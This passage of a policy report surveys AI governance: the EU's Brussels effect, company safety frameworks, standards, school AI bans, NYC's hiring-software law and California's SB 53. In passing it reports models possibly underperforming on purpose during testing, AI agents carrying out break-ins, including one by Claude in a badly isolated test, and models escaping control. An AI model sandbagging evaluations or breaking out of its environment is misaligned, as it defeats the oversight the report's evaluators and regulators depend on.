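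| Model that finds software flaws | Install updates, replace old systems | Test models, oversee access | Share results, coordinate release |
| Model that may help make a pathogen | Prepare for outbreaks | Test before release, screen DNA orders | Common minimum for developers and DNA suppliers |

### How one market's rules spread

A government can sometimes influence companies and countries outside its territory. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's version the *Brussels effect*. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, a company that must follow European rules to reach European customers may follow them everywhere, because selling one strict version of its product can be cheaper than selling two versions. In the *de jure* effect, foreign governments copy the law. The two effects can reinforce each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company that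 has already paid to comply has a reason to lobby for the same rules elsewhere, where the cost of complying will keep out competitors.

Early forecasts for the AI Act differed. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both effects for parts of the law, especially among large American companies with "high-risk" systems. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive new global standard.

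The evidence so far favours those who doubted that other countries would copy the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru as a country with AI laws modelled on the EU's and reports similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. A more recent search by Schwab and colleagues, which covered narrower duties, found four bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would make evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting mandatory for providers. None had passed by the end of July 2026. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another.

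The effect on companies, on which Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views, depends largely on whether they can divide the product by market. Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more risk assessments. Building the model is the main expense and is already done, so keeping two sets of paperwork adds little cost.

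Iradukunda (2025) had earlier argued the opposite, that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is expensive. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model, provided the EU specifies those requirements early enough to shape what developers build.

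Neither view fits every kind of safety measure. If a developer removes dangerous biology from the training data, or better protects the model's parameters from theft, people everywhere benefit. But a filter that scans conversations is separate software, which the developer can switch off outside Europe. One of the limits X put on Grok in January 2026 blocked it from generating images of real people in revealing clothing, but only in countries where such images were illegal. A company can also keep a product out of Europe altogether, as Meta did in 2024 with a Llama model that could process images. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for changes made during training and weakest for documents and filters.

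Some critics want the Brussels effect to be weaker still. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls it regulatory imperialism and argues that laws modelled on the GDPR have been costly for poorer countries. ITIF is an American think tank that receives money from technology companies, but its argument resembles Oates's point about arsenic. A law that suits a rich market with many trained regulators may cost too much elsewhere.

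### What differing rules cost

Complaints about a "patchwork" of laws often combine the cost of having any rule with the extra cost of having several that don't match. Only the extra cost is a reason to move a rule to a higher level of government. Suppose a company spends $500,000 on documents to comply with one law, and 80% of that work also counts toward complying with each of nine others. Each additional law then costs $100,000, so the total is $1.4 million, of which $900,000 comes from differences between the laws. An expense of that size would be minor for a frontier developer but could put a firm with fifteen employees out of business.

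Governments can reduce this cost by accepting one another's paperwork, even if their laws differ. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) finds that a company can reuse evidence across the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But a certificate under the ISO standard does not count as proof of compliance with the Act, so the company still has to show that separately.

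The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws is for privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), ITIF projected that if all fifty states had different privacy laws, complying with those of other states would cost American businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. ITIF receives industry funding, and only about twenty states have passed a comprehensive privacy law. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to AI, where many of the duties are different and some cover only a handful of developers.

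Uniform rules also have costs. Oates knew of one study, by Dinan and colleagues (1999), that compared a uniform national standard with local choice. It looked at radioactive contaminants in American drinking water. Households on the smallest water systems lost $650 or more a year from the uniform standard, after counting the health benefits, and only the very largest systems had a net gain.

For cars, by contrast, Oates accepted that manufacturers could not sensibly build fifty versions for fifty states, but he thought two standards might be worth having, as when California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. A rule that changes how a developer trains a model resembles a car standard, because each extra version of the model is very expensive. Rules on how employers, schools or landlords use AI are more like water standards because local needs differ, but a small software firm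 that sells to all of them may have to track every version of the rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists separate frameworks in California, Texas, Colorado and Illinois. The American dispute over whether federal law should override such state laws is partly about who bears the cost of complying with different rules.

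## How far do company commitments and technical standards go?

In July 2023, before any American state had a law on frontier models, seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect the trained parameters from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments filled three pages, set no penalties and gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them.

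Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each question separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%.

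A zero on a question means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its models' parameters. That may partly explain why the commitment to protect them had the lowest average score, about 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Some of the high scores are just as unreliable. The commitment to label AI-made images and sound averaged 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce them and could pass without doing anything.

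The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. All 16 described what their models can do, but they might have done so without a promise because it advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

### How a safety framework works

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. The twelve published frameworks differ widely, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development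 among the features that such frameworks share.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical company commitment. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three areas under these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Faked nude photographs and a teenager's dependence on a chatbot fall far below the threshold for severe harm, so OpenAI has to deal with them through other policies.

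OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI tests models during development and before release, using quick tests for frequent releases and slower studies to check that the quick tests are valid. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, testers must find a way around that or assume a cautiously high score.

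If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it from theft and block misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified strict enough safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so the halt could last a few days or several years.

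The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, first recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company has a vote. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The Critical threshold first became relevant in the summer of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra had done so and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The framework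 thus led OpenAI to publish the finding and accept the overhead of extra protection, but the company was also rewriting the framework that August, just as its strictest part began to matter.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve frameworks did badly at defining how much risk the companies would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, and used "may consider" instead of the firmer "will".

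The study graded companies' written commitments, not whether they kept them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results that its framework promised. A draft of that framework had set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, but the final version left the thresholds out. The graders work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclosed this conflict of interest and published their reasons for every score.

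The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the most recent ratings. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. The experts found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, which sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

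| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded | not graded |
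| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the higher one gives credit for any adequate public step, while the lower one compares a young industry with nuclear power. The companies' ranking is more informative than their scores, though it isn't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral, which did not answer the institute's survey, objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

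### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

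Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because quick biology tests no longer showed whether a model was dangerous and laboratory trials took too long. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

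The new policy keeps Anthropic's existing protections and turns many of the stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its promise, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. But that promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding. They also worry that a report of unacceptable risk, published as the model goes on sale, will never alarm governments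 as much as a pause would.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to accept the change. A company that expects to use its escape clause has a reason to play down the added risk, and they would rather it openly admitted that it won't stop alone. That is a good argument for dropping the pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of safety staffing, or a board vote before releasing very capable models, neither of which depends much on what competitors do.

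They also feared that other companies would follow. By July the Future of Life Institute's graders found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Anthropic's February decision cannot explain all of this, because OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals dates from April 2025, though Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause in October 2024. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between the February rewrite and the end of May. One revision let the trust that helps choose its board request outside reviews of the risk reports. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins that summer, so a company may stop without a firm promise to do so, but it then decides when to stop and for how long.

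### What a certificate proves

A company can also adopt a standard that someone else wrote. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, much as the older ISO 9001 covers how a factory manages quality. The organisation decides which activities to include, writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible, and assesses the risks and the effects on people. It chooses controls, explains why it has left out any of the 38 in the standard's annex, checks whether the controls work, and fixes any that don't. An outside auditor reads the documents and looks for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

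None of this sets a pass mark for a model. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a thousand, and a competitor finds that its own does so in one in ten. Both could be certified if each has assessed the risk, recorded why it accepts it and followed its own procedures. Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025, a year before the first known break-in by one of its models. The auditors' job was to examine Anthropic's management, not to predict what Claude would do in a badly isolated test, so they did not necessarily miss anything. A certificate is still useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone at the supplier is responsible for the risk and keeps records.

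The NIST framework, published in January 2023, does not offer certification. It groups risk management under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out who could be affected), measure (test) and manage (act on the results). A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST's newer work deals more directly with the models themselves. In early 2026 it published draft guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks, asked the public how to secure AI agents, and began an initiative on agent standards, including ways to identify an agent and limit what it may do. The summer's incidents suggest that this work was overdue. But NIST is a government agency, and its priorities can change with the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration told it to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the framework.

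### How a voluntary standard gains force

These standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them may lose money or a lawsuit. The strongest mechanism is the EU's "presumption of conformity", under which a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may use another method, but it must then show for itself that it complies, so most will choose the standard.

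Buyers can require a supplier to meet a standard by writing it into the contract. If the supplier doesn't comply, the buyer can withhold payment or leave. A ministry or hospital chain can impose conditions this way without any new law.

Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, if a business can't show how it controls its AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which gives businesses a reason to ask what they must do to stay covered. Insurers still have too few claims to know which standards reduce losses.

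In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and an accepted standard is evidence of that, though not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. An AI company could likewise follow every common practice and still lose. Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies more protection, because substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI supplement can be a defence when the state sues.

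### Why Europe's standards are late

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. The Act did not become final until 2024, so the drafters started while its requirements were still changing. They also need national delegations, made up largely of volunteers, to agree. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would not have been enough, because it focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures, and a first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment.

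That was too late for the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the delay to the standards was the main reason the EU postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The standards were still incomplete when the postponement became law in July 2026. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change, because providers of these models can rely on the EU's Code of Practice instead of a standard.

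The postponement spares companies from guessing how to comply. But applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will lack protections that the Act had promised by then. Making a law depend on a technical standard allows anyone who holds up the standard to delay the law as well.

### Who should write the rules

Critics object that the companies write their own rules. Developers choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Legislators then model laws on the developers' frameworks, as in California. Companies are also well represented on standards committees. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

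The companies' best reply is that they know the most. Anthropic had a framework two years before California required one, and it built and tested filters for dangerous biology before any law required them. A regulator that tried to write a testing manual without the developers' help would probably get it wrong, and the manual would soon be out of date.

Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them help design tests and safeguards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. That is a political choice, and all twelve frameworks define the acceptable level of risk poorly. The 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculated suggests that a legislature could start by requiring every frontier developer to do what at least one competitor has already promised.

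A company's expertise is also a poor reason to let it judge its own compliance. American aviation regulators relied on Boeing staff for much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, partly because those engineers understood the aircraft best. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress tightened the regulator's control over work delegated to manufacturers. AI companies now publish legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) wrote to match Californian and European requirements. Stelling and colleagues found Anthropic's equivalent less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy at the time. A company could therefore weaken some of its most ambitious promises without breaching the document that regulators enforce.

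## What can cities and school districts do?

Cities and school districts have almost no power over the companies that train AI models, but they run schools and services, buy a lot of software, license businesses and decide what people may build. Since 2021, for example, New York City has required shops and restaurants to post a sign if they collect face scans or other biometric data from customers. Some cities can also sue. American local governments get these powers from their states, which can usually take them back.

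### Two school systems switch off AI

The two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI in the first week of September 2026. Los Angeles had previously blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but both eased the restrictions within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2026 New York proposed a traffic-light scheme that left most decisions to individual teachers, then shelved it after parents objected.

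New York City has placed a one-year moratorium on generative AI that pupils use themselves. It covers nearly 600,000 children, from the city's programme for two-year-olds to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city bans companion chatbots in every grade. High schools can apply to join one of five pilots, which together may take at most 50,000 students. Most of the pilot tools are for brief use. For example, students may spend 15 minutes a week on Quill, a reading and writing tool, and 20 on Edia, a maths coach.

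The rule has exceptions for disabled pupils, English learners and career courses. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which pupils move up a year, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

Los Angeles went further and barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices. Before the ban, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship, K-12 Dive reported. Senior administrators imposed the ban on their own authority, which surprised the elected school board, according to Education Week (2026). The administrators cited the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. A committee is due to recommend longer-term rules by the end of the school year.

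Los Angeles enforces its ban with software that blocks generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). New York is disabling AI features in 38 programs but did not name them when it announced the policy, and officials admitted they had little data on how much AI its schools were using (Chalkbeat, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*, 2026).

Districts can easily block a chatbot's website, but many ordinary programs now contain generative AI. Google puts an AI summary above its search results, and the Los Angeles school district could only tell students not to interact with it. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor quoted in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), doubts that a district can simply turn the technology off. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls that a "lazy argument" for not trying,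 and expects restrictions to push companies into removing the worst features. She may be right, since few software companies would want to lose a customer with 600,000 pupils. But districts don't control the phones pupils use at home, where they do much of their homework.

Other districts may follow. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

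### What AI does to learning

The evidence on whether AI helps children learn is thin. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found that 52 of the 1,686 papers in a collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Only five of those 52 tested tools for pupils in American schools. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently.

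In an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye, those who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that included teachers' guidance and withheld the answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that access to AI raised American undergraduates' test scores and that a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write their essay. Students chose how to use it, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

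AI tutors have a mixed record too. The largest American school trial in the Stanford review gave some of 6,997 middle-school pupils an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. Those pupils practised more slowly than the others and did no better overall on a later test. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, pupils whose teachers built Google's Gemini into half their maths lessons gained about a quarter of a standard deviation in eight weeks, a substantial effect for that period. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which 165 pupils did at least as well with an AI tutor as with a human one. Human tutors checked each of the AI's messages before the pupil saw it. Google helped run the Sierra Leonean and British trials and makes the models they tested.

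Many students also ignore the tools. In two trials described in *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, 40% to 47% never opened the AI tutor, and the rest used it for an average of two to five minutes a week.

Trials like these cannot show what students do when nobody is watching. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for evidence of unsupervised chatbot use in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to manipulate on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. The fall was 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

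Among college students, a similar gap disappeared when someone supervised the test, which suggests that the unsupervised students were using AI rather than getting quicker at maths. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly in a later supervised test also fell by about 25%. If 70% used to get a question right, about 64% would now. The fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and nobody measured this in schoolchildren.

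If these patterns hold generally, New York's strictest rule applies to the age groups whose habits had changed least. Younger children may still need protection for other reasons, such as emotional attachment to a chatbot. But for older students, supervised work in class would probably do more than blocking software on school laptops, because supervision works regardless of what students have at home.

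New York lets teachers use AI for planning, which also carries some risk. In a trial with 193 teachers in Türkiye, giving teachers an AI assistant reduced their pupils' motivation and confidence, although nobody had told the pupils about it. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

New York has promised to study its moratorium and publish recommendations in April 2027. It will struggle to learn much about the younger grades, because it has removed AI from all of them at once and left no comparison group. Results from the high-school pilots may also be misleading, because schools apply to join and those that do may already be keener or better organised than the rest. Choosing at random among the applicants would cost the city little and make the results much more useful to other districts.

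### Conditions in a contract

San José, California, organised the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could share the work of writing contract conditions for AI suppliers. The coalition publishes free templates, including a fact sheet on which the supplier states the system's purpose, its training data, its test results and where it performs badly. Another template is a vendor agreement that a city can attach to its contract to make the supplier's promises about data, performance and incidents enforceable.

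San José also publishes a policy for its own staff and a register of the AI systems it has reviewed. The city reviews a system before buying it, and its guidelines warn employees that whatever they type into a chatbot may become public.

A city can set standards for a chatbot without understanding how the model works. New York's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. A city that wants a similar chatbot could have its lawyers write 200 test questions and require at least 190 correct answers before it pays, with no errors allowed on vouchers or wages. The contract could require the supplier to repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, since an update can introduce new mistakes. It could also let the city suspend payment if the supplier hides a serious error.

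The value of these conditions depends on how well they are checked. Suppliers fill in their own fact sheets and may use them as marketing, a concern that a study of such self-reports raises in its title, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). New York's schools require every supplier to sign a data agreement, explain what data it collects and meet security standards. The review currently covers only privacy and security, but the district has promised to start checking for bias and for whether a product helps students learn.

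A city also needs to know which AI tools it has bought. A 2026 state audit found that New York City could improve how it governs its own AI, including its reliance on agencies to report which tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026).

Large buyers, or buyers that act together, can sometimes win concessions even from a model's developer. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to offer school districts stronger contract protections for privacy and safety in Claude for Teachers after a teachers' union demanded them.

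### Suing the makers of fake nudes

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed people into nude images. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year. California lets the city attorneys of its largest cities sue under the state's unfair competition law on behalf of everyone in the state, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. Chiu was able to sue without a new AI law by arguing that the sites broke existing laws on intimate images and child abuse material and were therefore competing unlawfully.

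By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unreachable from California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. That is a good result for one city's legal department, and it came faster than the British and European investigations of Grok.

San Francisco's lawsuit did not end the trade. Operators are often abroad and hard to identify, and a site that blocks Californians can still serve users elsewhere. New sites can also use the same open-weight image models, whose makers the city did not sue. Most cities could not bring a similar case because they have no power to enforce state consumer law.

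### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-studied local AI rule, covers a narrower kind of AI than chatbots: software that scores or ranks job applicants and candidates for promotion. The council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

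The main test is an *impact ratio*. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break anti-discrimination laws.

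For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other 373 employers may have had no duty to publish an audit because they did not use a covered tool, but nobody outside the company could tell. The study's title refers to this situation, in which a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor a breach.

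The New York State Comptroller was more critical in a December 2025 audit. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. It has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

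Poor inspection therefore explains some of the failure, but the wording of the law and the city's rules also made inspection harder. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other, or is used to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview and conclude, without having to tell anyone, that the law does not apply.

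Publishing a poor ratio can also be riskier for a company than publishing nothing, because a rejected applicant's lawyer can use the ratio as evidence, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so fines can build up, but only after the department finds out.

The law also leaves much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. The rules also let an audit leave out some historical data if the summary discloses it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, found problems with data quality and with which groups the tests include.

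The city could fix the worst of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants, and to explain any claim that the law does not cover it. An employer that said nothing would then be in breach. The city could also place some duties on the vendors, who often hold data from many employers. Chatbots make a declaration more necessary, because a recruiter can now paste fifty CVs into one and ask for the best five without buying any hiring software.

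### Local rules in other countries

Some local governments abroad have much wider powers than an American city. Shanghai has about 25 million people and the rank of a province, and Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province, has special law-making powers. Both passed AI laws in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The laws mainly promote the industry. Where China has no standards of its own, Shenzhen lets companies try out low-risk products that meet international ones. Shanghai's law calls for a list of high-risk products that must pass a compliance review, but also for leniency towards minor offences.

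The education department of New South Wales, Australia, runs about 2,200 schools. In October 2025 it opened NSWEduChat, a chatbot it had built itself, to pupils from Year 5 (about age ten). The chatbot asks guiding questions instead of writing the pupil's essay. New York has banned generative AI for children of the same age, so the two systems have made opposite choices based on similar evidence. New South Wales controls the instructions its chatbot follows, unlike most districts that buy a commercial product. But the tutor in the disappointing American trial also gave hints, so a sensible design does not guarantee that pupils will learn more.

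### Data centres

Local governments often have their strongest legal power over the buildings that house AI. A council can refuse planning permission for a data centre or set conditions on the noise and water use that affect people nearby, but these powers cannot make an AI model safer. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre that would have needed the city's water. The developer continued to pursue the project outside the city limits, with a design that used less water for cooling.

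## What do American states require, and should federal law override them?

American states have much wider powers than their cities, and they can regulate AI developers directly unless federal law prevents it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three states' laws. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but some members want one that would override the state laws.

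### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such "kill switch" requirement in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

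California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the law's compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore doesn't cover fake nudes or bad medical advice.

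A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it manages models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with its reasons, within 30 days.

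Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

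SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes xAI's framework as bare-bones but finds that it still complies with the law. A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons on time.

The law gives special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Their employer may not punish them for warning the authorities, or a manager who could fix the problem, that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the work is legal. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

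Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. The penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

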